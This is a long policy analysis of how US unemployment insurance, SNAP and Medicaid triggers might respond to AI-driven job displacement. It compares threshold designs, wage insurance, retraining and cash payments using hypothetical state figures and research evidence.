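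Congress instead made deep cuts to Medicaid and SNAP, which people turn to when unemployment insurance runs out, in the 2025 budget law known as the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. The law requires states to start a Medicaid work test by 1 January 2027, unless the federal government gives them more time. Many adults under 65 will have to show 80 hours a month of work, study, training or volunteering, and looking for a job does not count on its own. People who fail the test also lose access to subsidised insurance on the ACA marketplaces. A worker who loses her job and her employer's health plan could therefore be denied Medicaid because she is out of work.

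SNAP already limited many adults without young children to three months of benefits in three years unless they worked 80 hours a month. The 2025 law raised the upper age for that limit from 54 to 64 and extended the limit to parents whose youngest child is 14 or older. People who draw unemployment benefits and meet the job-search rules are generally exempt. A 58-year-old in Florida could therefore start using up her three months of SNAP just as her 12 weeks of unemployment benefits end.

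Both programmes have local triggers that can suspend these rules, but Congress set them high. A state can ask to excuse Medicaid recipients in counties where unemployment is at least 8%, or 1.5 times the national rate if that is lower. In most of the country, a SNAP waiver now requires local unemployment above 10%. Before the 2025 law, a state could get a SNAP waiver by qualifying for extended unemployment benefits. Legislators who want to take OpenAI's first step could restore that link at little administrative cost.

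### The trigger already in federal law

Extended Benefits is a joint federal and state programme that continues payments after regular unemployment insurance runs out. It adds up to 13 or 20 weeks, depending partly on economic conditions in the state, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Unemployment Insurance*. Two statistics can trigger it. The insured unemployment rate is the number of people claiming regular benefits divided by the number of jobs the insurance covers. The total unemployment rate, the more familiar figure, comes from a household survey and includes jobless people who never claimed benefits.

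| Test | Who uses it | Condition | Extra weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insured rate with comparison | Every state | 13-week average of at least 5%, and at least 120% of the average for the same weeks in the previous two years | Up to 13 |
| Insured rate alone | States that choose it | 13-week average of at least 6% | Up to 13 |
| Total rate | States that choose it | Three-month average of at least 6.5%, and at least 110% of the same months in either of the previous two years | Up to 13 |
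| Total rate, higher tier | States that use the total rate | Three-month average of at least 8%, with the same 110% comparison | Up to 20 |

Workers also get fewer extra weeks in states with short regular benefits. The lower tier adds 13 weeks or half of a worker's regular entitlement, whichever is less, so someone with 12 regular weeks gets six more. An ordinary recession could trigger the programme in North Carolina and still leave that worker with 18 weeks in all, eight fewer than most states offer in good times.

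The comparison with earlier years is a problem if AI displacement lasts. Suppose unemployment in a state jumps from 4% to 7% and stays there. For two years, the rate is more than 110% of at least one earlier reading. After that, the earlier readings are also 7%, so the extra weeks stop even though no more people have found work. Congress faced this problem after the 2008 financial crisis and temporarily let states look back three years. If AI removes jobs permanently, the comparison would have to be dropped or cover a much longer period.

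### A state that loses 200,000 jobs to AI

In a hypothetical state with a workforce of 10 million and 4% unemployment, 400,000 people are out of work. If AI then leads employers to lay off 200,000 more, and none finds a new job straight away, unemployment reaches 6%. That is 150% of the earlier rate, which passes the 110% comparison, but the state gets no extra weeks of benefits because it is 50,000 unemployed people short of the 6.5% level.

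The insured unemployment rate is even lower. If 120,000 people were already claiming benefits and every newly laid-off worker claims too, the state has 320,000 claimants and roughly 9.4 million covered jobs, a rate of 3.4%, which is below the 5% threshold. In practice, some laid-off workers would not claim, so the rate would be lower. States that make claiming difficult reduce this rate further, which makes their residents less likely to get the extra help that depends on it.

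People who give up looking for work also make the trigger harder to reach, because the unemployment rate counts only those who are searching as unemployed. If 60,000 of the displaced workers stopped looking, the rate would fall from 6% to about 5.4%, even though none of them had found work.

If half of the 200,000 were still jobless after 26 weeks, missing the threshold would deny them a combined $585 million, assuming each would have received $450 a week for 13 more weeks. There would be no statewide relief from SNAP or Medicaid work rules either, since 6% is below both programs' levels, though some counties might qualify.

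A trigger based on the change in unemployment would work very differently. The economist Claudia Sahm proposed in 2019 that the government send payments to households when the three-month average of the national rate rises half a percentage point above its low of the previous 12 months. In the hypothetical state, 50,000 layoffs would be enough to meet that threshold. The weakness of this kind of trigger is that it can give false alarms. Sahm's measure passed the threshold in the summer of 2024 without a recession, and a programme tied to it would have paid out for a slowdown that most households barely noticed. A false alarm would cost fairly little if it only lengthened unemployment benefits, because only people who had used up their regular weeks would collect, but it would cost much more if it sent cash to everyone.

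### Automatic support or a vote in Congress

Congress has passed temporary expansions nine times because Extended Benefits has done so little, according to the Washington Center. The votes tend to come late, and the programmes tend to end on a date chosen in advance. After a recession began in December 2007, Congress did not act until the following June. About 1.3 million people lost benefits at once when an emergency programme ended in December 2013. Congress let another programme's extra $600 a week lapse at the end of July 2020, when unemployment was still above 10%. An automatic rule would tie the end date to the labour market.

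The argument for leaving the decision to Congress is that no one can design the right response to a shock before knowing what it is. In 2020, lawmakers needed to support people who could not safely work, a need no one would have written into a recession trigger. A permanent rule also commits future budgets to spending that may prove misdirected. These are good reasons for Congress to vote on the unusual parts of a response, but weak reasons for it to vote on how long ordinary unemployment benefits last, since every deep recession makes it harder to find work quickly.

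The Government Accountability Office (GAO) has listed ways to strengthen automatic support. They include unemployment benefits that temporarily reach more people, pay more and last longer, as well as larger SNAP payments and federal money for short-time work, in which an employer cuts hours instead of staff and the state makes up part of the lost pay. GAO endorsed only one option, its earlier recommendation that Congress make Medicaid respond better to downturns.

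Supporters of automatic aid disagree about whether to design it around AI. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* recommends general tools that could have handled the Industrial Revolution, the dot-com bust or a financial crisis. The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* also seeks to reduce the harm of losing a job "for any reason". In *A policy framework for AI’s impact on work* (2026), Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, ties its proposals to the severity of the damage. According to Windfall Trust's *Brief #14*, Anthropic proposes wage insurance and capital accounts now, expanded unemployment insurance if joblessness reaches recession levels, and payments resembling a universal basic income only if unemployment reaches unprecedented levels.

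The most recent addition is Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation*, published in November 2026. It argues that policies that would help workers today should be passed even though nobody knows how fast or how far AI will displace them. The think tank's column on excluded workers makes more specific recommendations for unemployment insurance: federal minimum standards, more money for administration, coverage for non-traditional workers, and triggers for periods of "rapid-onset unemployment". The first three would be worth having even without AI. The triggers need a careful definition of "rapid", because AI could also reduce employment gradually over several years.

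Wyden's bill would rewrite the Extended Benefits triggers and have the federal government pay the whole cost, which would remove a state's financial reason to avoid them. *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026) reports that, at one trigger level, benefits could last 52 weeks once unemployment reached 8.5%. The national rate has passed 8.5% in only four downturns since the Second World War. In the hypothetical state, employers would have to lay off 450,000 people to reach that rate. An earlier reform bill would also have ended the rule that makes a state wait 13 weeks before starting a new period of extended benefits, according to a summary by the Office of Senator Bennet (2025), one of Wyden's cosponsors. Without that change, a state could not restart extended benefits for a second wave of layoffs soon after the first.

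Blake thought the bill was unlikely to pass because Republicans controlled the Finance Committee. Republicans lost the Senate in November, so its chances should improve if Wyden reintroduces it in January, but President Trump could still veto it.

### Triggers by place, occupation, wages and time out of work

Statewide averages can hide severe local damage. Suppose 120,000 of the 200,000 layoffs hit one metropolitan area with a workforce of 1.5 million. Unemployment there would rise from 4% to 12%, while the statewide rate would be 6%. A regional trigger would detect this, but someone laid off by the same company who lived just outside the boundary would get nothing. The table applies several possible triggers to the same state. The levels for all but the first two are illustrative.

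| Trigger | Level | Result in the hypothetical state | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| State unemployment | 6.5% | Off, at 6% | Misses local or moderate damage |
| Rise in unemployment | Half a point above the 12-month low | On after 50,000 layoffs | False alarms |
| Regional unemployment | 6.5% in a metropolitan area | On, at 12% | Excludes people across the boundary |
| Occupation | Employment down 10% in a year | On for some jobs, perhaps a year late | Lawmakers may pick the wrong jobs |
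| Wage share | Workers' share of income down two points | Unclear, since the main official series is national | Can move without layoffs |
| Long-term joblessness | 2% of the workforce out of work for 27 weeks | On in about the seventh month | Help arrives after savings have gone |

AI affects some kinds of work much sooner than others, so occupation seems like a natural measure, but the official data are hard to use this way. The detailed count of jobs by occupation is annual and combines several years of surveys, and the monthly household survey is too small to track a group like claims processors in one state. The Argument uses radiologists to show the risk of choosing occupations in advance. Many people expected AI to replace radiologists, and a subsidy reserved for them would have gone to a group that turned out not to need it.

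The wage share is the part of national income that goes to workers. In the business sector, it fell to about 54% in late 2025, the lowest since the series began in 1947. It had been declining for much of this century, partly because of trade and weaker unions. A sharp further fall would be a good reason to rethink taxes, but it wouldn't reliably show who needs unemployment benefits, because a boom in profits can lower the share even if nobody loses a job.

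Long-term unemployment is the closest measure of real hardship. Brown (2026), in *Van Hollen Bill Would Create Federally Backed Jobs For Long-Term Unemployed Workers*, puts the number of long-term unemployed at 2 million, a little over 1% of the national workforce. The official definition starts at 27 weeks, so a worker in a state that pays benefits for 12 weeks would go 15 weeks without them before she was counted.

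Some displaced workers take part-time jobs and are no longer counted as unemployed. *A Plan for Economic Security in an AI Future* tracks them using the gap between the official unemployment rate and a broader rate that also counts part-time workers who want full-time hours. It also compares wage growth with inflation. Both figures already exist, so a legislature could add them as a second test. However, prices can rise faster than wages for reasons unrelated to AI, as they did in 2022.

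No single measure covers all of these cases. A workable law could extend benefits when either the state or metropolitan unemployment rate reached a moderate level or rose quickly, regardless of the cause. It could then continue them while long-term unemployment stayed high.

### Why it is hard to blame AI for a lost job

Suppose the claims processor's employer installs an AI system, loses a large customer, and closes her department in the same quarter. Her manager may not know whether the AI system or the lost customer was decisive. The company might have kept her if it had kept the customer, or it might have sent her work to a cheaper office abroad if it had not bought the system. Saying that AI caused her job loss means estimating what the company would have done without it.

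Companies also have reasons to give the wrong answer. An executive who over-hired can present layoffs as modernisation, which pleases investors more than admitting to weak sales. The Economic Policy Institute (2026) thinks some of this "AI-washing" is likely. Other employers may avoid mentioning AI because they fear angry staff and bad publicity. AI can also displace workers at companies that don't use it. For example, a translation agency may lay people off because its clients have started using AI to translate documents themselves.

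The United States has tried tying aid to the cause of a job loss before. Trade Adjustment Assistance supported workers who lost jobs to foreign competition, but groups of workers had to petition the Labor Department, which investigated whether imports had "contributed importantly" to their layoffs. Equitable Growth (2026) draws lessons about AI from the programme, whose limited reach was one of its main disappointments. AI use is harder to trace than imports, which pass through customs, because a company can start using a model with a monthly subscription that no government records.

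One part of Wyden's bill has the same problem. Its longer unemployment benefits would be open to people who lost jobs for any reason, but a separate programme, Transition Wages, would give up to 26 more weeks to people displaced by technological change while they retrain. Employers and workers would both have a reason to blame technology, especially if the federal government paid. If the state instead recovered the cost through the employer's unemployment tax, the employer would have a reason to deny that technology was the cause. The simplest remedy would be to offer the extra weeks to anyone in approved training.

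### Making employers report AI layoffs

Better reporting would still help governments see what is happening. Federal law already requires companies with 100 or more workers to issue a WARN notice at least 60 days before a large layoff. In March 2025, New York added a box to its form for employers to tick if AI or automation was involved. Bloomberg reported in early 2026 that none of the roughly 160 companies that had filed notices since the change had ticked it. Governments can't tell from the form whether AI caused almost none of the job losses in these layoffs or employers saw no benefit in admitting its role.

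Counts based on voluntary announcements are higher. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 54,836 planned job cuts in 2025 for which employers cited AI, about 4.5% of all the cuts it recorded. American employers lay off or dismiss roughly 1.7 million people in an ordinary month, so even if every announcement was accurate, AI accounted for a very small share of layoffs and dismissals.

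Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act in November 2025. The bill would require large companies and federal agencies to report each quarter how many people they had laid off, hired and retrained because of AI. They would also report jobs they had decided not to fill, which neither WARN notices nor Challenger's count includes. The figures would still depend on each employer's judgment of whether AI was the cause.

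GovAI's *Addressing the U.S. Labor Market Impacts of Advanced AI* recommends frequent data on AI adoption and better tracking of how workers move between jobs. Researchers could then compare similar companies that adopted AI at different times, without asking anyone to assign blame. Free Systems' *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* calls for AI companies to add their own usage data, but cautions that this data may be of limited use without better government statistics. Usage data can show that insurers are using a model heavily, but not whether their claims processors are now unemployed or have moved to other work.

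### What the studies and official data show

National figures for 2026 do not show mass displacement. In June, Brookings described a strong economy with low overall unemployment, and in October, Blake reported that AI-related job cuts were still concentrated in technology companies. The federal Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) counts layoffs every month but does not ask employers the reasons for them, so researchers compare jobs that AI can do well with jobs that it cannot.

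The most worrying results concern young workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, the Stanford economists whose paper OpenAI cited in its Workforce Blueprint, used payroll records covering millions of people. In the first version of their study, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13% since late 2022 relative to less exposed occupations. The comparison was between workers at the same companies, so the gap doesn't just reflect bad years at particular firms. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew.

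Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic looked at the government's household survey in March 2026. They rated each occupation's exposure to AI by what language models could do in theory and what people used Claude for. Unemployment had not risen systematically among workers in the most exposed jobs, but young people were about 14% less likely to start a job in those occupations than in 2022, a result that was barely statistically significant. Anthropic sells the technology it is studying, but the finding fits the payroll evidence reasonably well, since both studies found a change in who gets hired.

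Free Systems notes that the unemployment rate for recent graduates rose above the rate for all workers in late 2018, four years before ChatGPT's release. AI cannot have started that trend, though it may have made it worse.

Executives expect AI to affect employment more than it has so far. Yotzov, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues surveyed almost 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and published the results in February 2026. More than 80% of the firms reported that AI had not affected their employment or productivity over the previous three years. On average, they expected it to reduce their employment by 0.7% over the next three. In the hypothetical state, that would be about 67,000 jobs, and unemployment would rise to around 4.7% if none of those workers found another job. Spread evenly over three years, the rise would be less than a quarter of a percentage point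 a year, which is too small to activate the existing trigger and too slow to activate Sahm's.

Longer-term forecasts vary far more. Free Systems reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute asked economists to assume rapid progress in AI, their median forecast for unemployment in 2030 was only 6%. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has warned of 10% to 20% within five years. Unemployment that high would set off every unemployment-based trigger in the table, so the exact threshold would hardly matter. At 6%, a typical state would look like the hypothetical one and receive nothing under the 6.5% test. Free Systems also guesses that a two-point rise in unemployment, widely blamed on AI, would cause a political backlash. Unemployment rises by the same amount in the hypothetical state, so if that guess is right, voters there would be angry about AI layoffs while the automatic programme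 stayed off.

### How a trigger could fail

Even a trigger set at the right level can expand benefits too late. Suppose the state's employers lay off 260,000 people at the start of January, enough to push unemployment to 6.6%. The three-month average won't cross 6.5% until it covers January to March, and the March figures appear in the second half of April. Extended benefits begin in the third week after that, around the middle of May. Someone with 26 weeks of regular benefits would have no gap, but in Florida or North Carolina her payments would have stopped at the beginning of April.

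Figures can also be missing or wrong. BLS never published an unemployment rate for October 2025, because a government shutdown stopped the household survey. Early in 2026 it cut its estimate of employment in March 2025 by about 900,000 jobs, so a trigger based on the first payroll figures would have stayed off too long. A law can name a substitute statistic for missing months and require back payments after a large revision.

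Politicians can override an automatic rule at several points. About half the states withdrew early from at least one federal pandemic programme in the summer of 2021, because their governors believed the money discouraged people from returning to work. In August 2025 President Trump dismissed the head of BLS hours after a weak jobs report. There is no evidence that anyone falsified the figures before or after the dismissal, but a programme worth billions would give future presidents another reason to care who runs the agency. Congress could protect the trigger by making the federal payments mandatory in every state and giving officials no discretion over the calculation. A later Congress could still repeal the trigger, as the change to SNAP waivers shows.

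If extra support depended on reported mass layoffs, a company could avoid triggering it by dismissing people in groups just small enough not to require a notice. A trigger based on the household survey is much harder to manipulate because no company or state controls who answers it.

Job losses are hardest to detect at a company that shrinks without laying anyone off. For example, an insurer with 10,000 employees might lose 12% of them each year, use AI to cover for half of those who leave, and hire replacements for the rest. Its workforce would shrink by 6% a year, and after five years about 2,700 jobs would be gone without a WARN notice, an AI layoff or a claim for unemployment benefits. The people who would have filled those jobs are mostly young and lack the earnings record needed to qualify for unemployment insurance. They raise the total unemployment rate if they are looking for work,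 but never the insured unemployment rate, and those who stay in education or stop searching are not counted in either.

Most of the evidence so far points to this kind of loss. Legislators could track the share of people in their twenties who have a job, which the household survey already measures, and have a sustained fall trigger an expansion of the safety net. Extra weeks of unemployment insurance would not help these applicants. Wyden's bill includes a jobseeker's allowance for people outside the regular system, which Equitable Growth would also extend to people entering the labour market for the first time. The allowance would need a reliable way to verify claimants' identities, or it would repeat PUA's losses.

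## Choosing what displaced workers receive

Once a trigger activates extra support, governments still have to choose among the cash, training and wage insurance that OpenAI lists. The Decoder reports that the training would come as vouchers and unemployment benefits would become more flexible. OpenAI presents pathways into care, education and community work as a separate idea, without a trigger.

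Each kind of help creates different incentives. The claims processor would receive unemployment benefits until she finds a job, and wage insurance only after she starts one. A training voucher helps her only if she enrols, but she would receive cash whatever she does. To compare them, suppose she earned $50,000 a year, the jobs she can now find pay $40,000, and her state pays unemployment benefits of $450 a week for 26 weeks.

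### How wage insurance pays

Researchers have proposed wage insurance since at least the late 1980s, according to *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021).

Wage insurance is meant for people who lose a good, long-held job. LaLonde (2007), in *The Case for Wage Insurance*, argued that job loss does these workers lasting harm because their next jobs often pay far less. LaLonde, Louis Jacobson and Daniel Sullivan had shown this in 1993 with records from Pennsylvania, where long-serving workers who lost jobs in the early 1980s were still earning about 25% less than expected several years later.

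Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), the federal programme for workers hurt by imports, included a small wage insurance scheme. It paid workers aged 50 or over half the gap between their old and new wages, up to $10,000 over two years. They could earn no more than $50,000 a year in the new job, and usually had to work full-time for a different employer. The original version, created by Congress in 2002, also required them to find the job within 26 weeks. TAA has accepted no new groups of workers since July 2022.

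| Old pay | New pay | Half the gap, per year | Total over two years | What limits the payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $46,000 | $2,000 | $4,000 | The size of the gap |
| $50,000 | $40,000 | $5,000 | $10,000 | She reaches the cap just as the two years end |
| $50,000 | $34,900 | $7,550 | $10,000 | She reaches the cap after about 16 months |
| $70,000 | $45,000 | $12,500 | $10,000 | She reaches the cap in under 10 months |
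| $80,000 | $55,000 | $12,500 | $0 | New pay is over the $50,000 limit |

The claims processor would therefore live on $45,000 a year for two years and on $40,000 after that. This gives her time to adjust but makes up little of the long-term loss. Steven Davis and Till von Wachter estimated in 2011 that men who lost an established job at a larger company lost about 1.4 years' worth of earnings over the rest of their careers, or 2.8 years' worth when unemployment was above 8% at the time. On a $50,000 salary that is $70,000 or $140,000, so the extra $10,000 she receives over two years would cover at most a seventh of the loss.

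The $50,000 limit also needs updating. A worker who used to earn $70,000 would collect the full $10,000 if her new job paid $50,000, but nothing if it paid a dollar more. Many office workers whose jobs AI can do would be over the limit even after a large pay cut. Legislators could raise the limit and reduce the payment gradually above it.

### Does wage insurance get people back to work?

Without wage insurance, taking the $40,000 job raises the claims processor's weekly income from $450 in benefits to $769. Wage insurance adds another $96 a week, which makes the gain from accepting the job about 30% larger. It also makes her less choosy, because with half the gap covered, a $44,000 job would raise her income by only $2,000 over a $40,000 one, instead of $4,000. She might stop looking too soon and take a job that pays less for the rest of her career.

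The best evidence suggests that the faster return to work matters more. In *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, Hyman, Kovak and Leive matched Census Bureau records of workers and employers to TAA petitions. They compared people just over 50, who qualified for wage insurance under the programme's age rule, with otherwise similar people just under 50, who did not. Eligible workers were more likely to have a job in the first two years after losing their old one, and they earned more in total over the longer run. Most of the gain came from spending less time out of work. If wage insurance had mainly pushed people into bad jobs, their total earnings should have fallen.

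The three economists also found that the programme paid for itself. In *Wage Insurance* (2024), their summary for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, they explain that eligible workers collected fewer benefits and paid tax on their higher earnings.

That result may not carry over to a general programme. TAA offered people in training up to 130 weeks of income support as well as tuition, so the government saved a lot whenever someone went back to work early. Most displaced workers can get only 26 weeks of unemployment benefits, so the government has less to save. For each week sooner that the claims processor starts work, it saves $450 in benefits and collects about $118 in payroll tax. Leaving income tax aside, she would have to start nearly 18 weeks sooner to cover the $10,000. A general programme could still be worth its cost, but legislators should not count on it to pay for itself.

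An earlier Canadian experiment was less encouraging. In the mid-1990s, the Earnings Supplement Project offered randomly chosen displaced workers 75% of their lost earnings for up to two years if they found full-time work within 26 weeks. The offer raised the share who found such work in time by only about four percentage points and barely reduced unemployment claims. Random assignment gave the Canadian trial the stronger design, but the American study followed a real programme for longer. Both studied established workers who could find another job, and the American estimate strictly applies only to people around 50.

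A legislator would learn little from either about young people who cannot get a first job and so have no previous wage to insure. The evidence of harm from AI is strongest so far for this group.

### Who should qualify, and for what loss

OpenAI's wording could allow a narrow scheme. Searchlight Institute's *Will OpenAI keep its promise to 'Keep People First?'* objects to OpenAI's offer of temporary help for workers affected by "industry-specific displacement", comparing it to the restrictive eligibility rules of Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA). Searchlight wants Congress to expand programmes for everyone who loses a job, including people who cannot prove that AI was the cause. President Obama's final budget proposal, the subject of NELP's *Is Wage Insurance a Worthwhile Option for Displaced Workers?*, would have partly met this aim. It offered the same wage insurance payments as TAA to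 workers of any age who had spent at least three years with their old employer and earned less than $50,000 in the new job.

The scheme also has to define the loss. If it compares annual earnings, the government replaces half of the pay that someone loses by choosing to work less. Comparing hourly wages avoids this but gives nothing to a worker who can find only part-time work at her old rate. Employers could also offer lower wages because the government would cover half of the cut, especially in a town where one company is about to hire many displaced workers.

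Severance pay avoids most of these problems because it depends on how long someone held the old job, not on what happens next. Parsons (2023), in *How should job displacement wage losses be insured?*, notes that many countries require it for this purpose. But a worker who finds an equally good job the following week gets as much as one whose pay falls by half. US federal law does not require severance pay.

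### What transition insurance would cost

In October 2026, the Brookings Institution published *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* by Robert Litan, an economist who has promoted wage insurance for more than two decades. The plan gives new details and costs for a version aimed at AI. In 2001, Litan and Lori Kletzer had proposed covering half of lost wages, up to $10,000 a year, for displaced workers who had held their old job for at least two years. Payments would have stopped two years after the job loss, so anyone who waited to take a job would have lost part of the subsidy. They estimated the cost at less than $5 billion a year at the low unemployment of the late 1990s.

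The cost of any such scheme depends mainly on how many people claim and how much each collects. In a hypothetical example separate from Litan's figures, if 1% of America's roughly 160 million workers qualified each year and each collected $10,000, the scheme would cost $16 billion a year before administration, which would require an annual premium of $100 per worker. If AI tripled the number of claims, the premium would have to rise to $300.

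A voluntary scheme would cost its members much more because, as with opt-in paid leave, it would mostly attract workers at higher risk of claiming. If the only buyers were workers with a one-in-ten chance of claiming, the premium would be $1,000 a year, and the workers most at risk often have the least money to pay it. Private insurers would also struggle to cover job losses from AI, which could produce many claims at once, as an earthquake does. A workable plan therefore probably needs compulsory premiums and a federal guarantee.

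Kling (2006), in *Fundamental restructuring of unemployment insurance*, suggested using existing money instead. Workers would cover ordinary spells of unemployment from personal accounts, borrowing if necessary, and the government would spend what it saved on people whose wages had fallen. This would direct help to workers with larger losses without a big new tax, but many low-paid workers would return to work in debt.

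### Training for another occupation

The think tank Third Way calls skills "the most powerful defense against technological disruption". Training is also the remedy politicians find easiest to support, because it is meant to restore a worker's earnings, not just compensate her for losing them. The main drawback for her is usually the time it takes. If the claims processor spends a year on a course, she gives up the $40,000 she could have earned, and her unemployment benefits run out halfway through.

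Benjamin Hyman, who also worked on the wage insurance study, found the most favourable evidence from a federal programme. In a 2018 paper he compared similar workers whose TAA petitions went to different Labor Department investigators, some of whom approved petitions more readily than others. Workers who got help gave up about $10,000 in income while they trained, but after ten years they had earned about $50,000 more in total than those who did not. Their yearly advantage shrank to nothing by the tenth year. Hyman measured the effect of the whole package, including long income support, so he could not attribute the gain to the training alone.

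Other evaluations are less favourable. Mathematica, a research firm, compared TAA participants with similar unemployment claimants and found that participants were still earning less four years after losing their jobs. That comparison is less reliable than Hyman's, because people who chose TAA may have had worse prospects to begin with. *Adjusting to Automation* reports that only 37% of TAA participants who received training found work in the occupation they had trained for.

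A large randomised trial of the Workforce Investment Act, then the main federal training law, provides stronger evidence. Researchers gave jobseekers in 28 areas different levels of help. One-to-one assistance from staff raised earnings, but access to training money brought no further gain within 30 months. Many people without the federal money had found training elsewhere, which narrowed the difference between the groups, and 30 months may be too short for a long course to raise earnings. Even so, the result suggests that a voucher without good advice may achieve little.

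The gains from retraining also depend on what people study. Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan found in 2005 that a year of community college raised the long-run earnings of displaced workers in Washington State by about 9% for men and 13% for women. Almost all the benefit came from technical courses, mathematics and science. Lawrence Katz and colleagues reviewed randomised trials of several programmes that train people for particular local employers in 2022, and found earnings gains of roughly a tenth to a third. Most of these programmes screen applicants carefully, and their students tend to be younger and poorer than a typical mid-career worker.

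OpenAI's vouchers would let workers choose their own courses. The Economic Security Project favours this kind of autonomy. Drawing on Jacob Leibenluft's account of past trade programmes, it adds that help must be fast and large enough to match the disruption. But the programmes with the best results limit the choice to jobs employers are trying to fill. A government could combine worker choice with a focus on such jobs by letting workers use a voucher at any provider that publishes its graduates' employment and pay, and by paying part of the fee only after the worker is hired.

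### When AI reaches the new job too

The value of training depends on how long the new occupation lasts. The claims processor might train as a medical coder or a bookkeeper, which would use her experience, but AI systems can already do much of that work.

Suppose a displaced worker can take a $40,000 job now or a free one-year course that leads to a $50,000 job. During the course she gives up $40,000 in wages and collects $11,700 in benefits, so it costs her $28,300. At $10,000 a year in extra pay, she needs nearly three years in the new job to break even. If AI eliminates that job after two years, she would have been better off taking the $40,000 job. A six-month course leading to the same $50,000 job would cost her $8,300 after benefits and pay off in ten months. These figures assume she could have started the $40,000 job immediately. If nobody was hiring, training would cost her much less.

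Faster progress in AI therefore strengthens the case for short courses, training on the job, and support that a worker can use more than once. It also makes Hyman's study a weaker guide, because its participants had ten years to benefit. OpenAI's tax proposals include wage-linked incentives for companies that keep and retrain their workers, according to The Decoder. These incentives could help, since an employer knows better than a government agency which tasks it will still need people to do. They could also reward companies for training they would have provided anyway.

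Retraining is also limited by capacity, because colleges need time to hire instructors and write courses. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts* questions whether the pilots, grants and tax credits now before Congress could grow quickly enough if AI displaced people faster than past technologies did. *Solidarity Insurance for AI* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2026) proposes adding capacity by having unions run retraining alongside unemployment benefits.

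Not everyone who loses work to AI needs retraining. Manning, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* that 26.5 million of the 37.1 million American workers most exposed to AI are in jobs where people are, on average, well placed to change jobs. Another 6.1 million, mostly in clerical and administrative work, are poorly placed to do so because they have little in savings, are older, have narrow skills or live where there are few other jobs. About 86% of them are women. The claims processor probably belongs to this group, and so do many of the workers for whom a long course is riskiest, such as 60-year-olds, who have few working years left to recover its cost.

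### Cash without conditions

Cash is the simplest kind of help to use. It can pay for rent, a car repair or a move to another city, and recipients do not have to find a job or a course first. Because it lacks that requirement, it also does the least to encourage a return to work.

Altman helped fund the largest recent American trial of monthly cash payments. DiFeliciantonio (2024) reported that OpenAI did too, partly because Altman and some AI researchers feared that their technology could one day make many office workers obsolete. The nonprofit OpenResearch ran the study in Texas and Illinois from November 2020 to October 2023. It enrolled 3,000 people aged 21 to 40 whose households had earned an average of about $30,000 in 2019. The study randomly assigned 1,000 of them to receive $1,000 a month and the other 2,000 to receive $50 a month as a comparison group.

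Eva Vivalt and colleagues published the first results in July 2024. People who received the larger payment worked about 1.3 hours less a week than the comparison group and were two percentage points less likely to have a job. Not counting the cash, they earned about $1,500 a year less. They had received $11,400 a year more than the comparison group, so each extra dollar of cash reduced their own earnings by about 13 cents. Their partners also worked less. Recipients spent more on food, rent and transport and had more leisure, but they did not get the better jobs that many supporters of guaranteed income had hoped for.

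Other trials had mixed results. In Stockton, California, 125 residents received $500 a month starting in 2019. The share in full-time work rose from 28% to 40% in the first year, compared with 32% to 37% in the control group, but the trial was small and the pandemic disrupted its second year. Baby's First Years gave 400 low-income mothers $333 a month and another 600 $20 a month. It found no clear overall effect on the mothers' employment and no detectable improvement in their children's development by age four. Together, the trials suggest that payments of this size lead people to work somewhat less, but that few stop working altogether.

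None of them tested what happens after a mass layoff. Austrian severance pay is a closer match. Workers who lost a job after three years received two months' salary, while those just short of three years received nothing. David Card, Raj Chetty and Andrea Weber found in 2007 that the payment lowered the rate at which people found work by 8% to 12%, and that the extra time did not lead to better-paid jobs. A cash payment would probably have a similar effect on the claims processor, making her search a little longer and less desperate.

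Solon and Gramm argue in *Government Won't Help the AI Job Transition* that such safety nets have failed before and could idle millions of workers. Marinescu addresses this kind of concern in *Resilient by Design*, where she writes that research generally finds limited effects on work, and that the effects matter less if AI makes jobs scarce. Her second point is more important, because if ten people are competing for each job and one stops looking, an employer still fills it, whereas the job would go undone if there were plenty of vacancies. Most of the existing trials took place in a strong labour market, so they probably overstate the harm that cash would do in a weak one.

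Cost is a more serious objection to paying everyone. Paying a million displaced workers $1,000 a month for six months would cost $6 billion. Paying every American adult the same monthly amount would cost about $3.2 trillion a year, nearly half of current federal spending. Congress would also have to exempt the money from the income tests for SNAP and Medicaid, or some recipients would lose food or health benefits. OpenAI's proposed Public Wealth Fund would also pay cash, but to all citizens and in amounts that depend on the fund's returns.

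### Moving into care, education and community work

OpenAI expects demand for human workers to last longest in work that depends on human contact. Brookings has published an optimistic version of the same idea, in which the gains from AI pay for small classes, unhurried nurses and good home care for older people. There is plenty of such work, but displaced workers need someone to pay them a living wage to do it.

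Home health and personal care aides are the largest group of care workers in the United States, with about 4.3 million jobs in 2024. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects around 740,000 more by 2034, one of the biggest increases of any occupation. Even if no one else applied, those new jobs would be enough for only 12% of the 6.1 million workers whom Manning and colleagues consider least able to adapt. The bureau also expects more than 700,000 openings a year, but most of them come from aides leaving, often for better pay. It expects the number of childcare workers to fall slightly.

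OpenAI's own forecast points to a similar shortage. In an analysis of more than 900 occupations covering 152 million jobs, OpenAI puts 18% of jobs (about 27 million) at high risk of automation and 12% (about 18 million) in a group that could grow with AI, including tutors, mental-health counsellors and some health professionals. If a third of the high-risk jobs disappeared, the second group would have to grow by half to absorb the workers. OpenAI reasons that AI will lower the cost of these services and bring in new customers, but a family that finds tutoring too expensive might use a chatbot instead.

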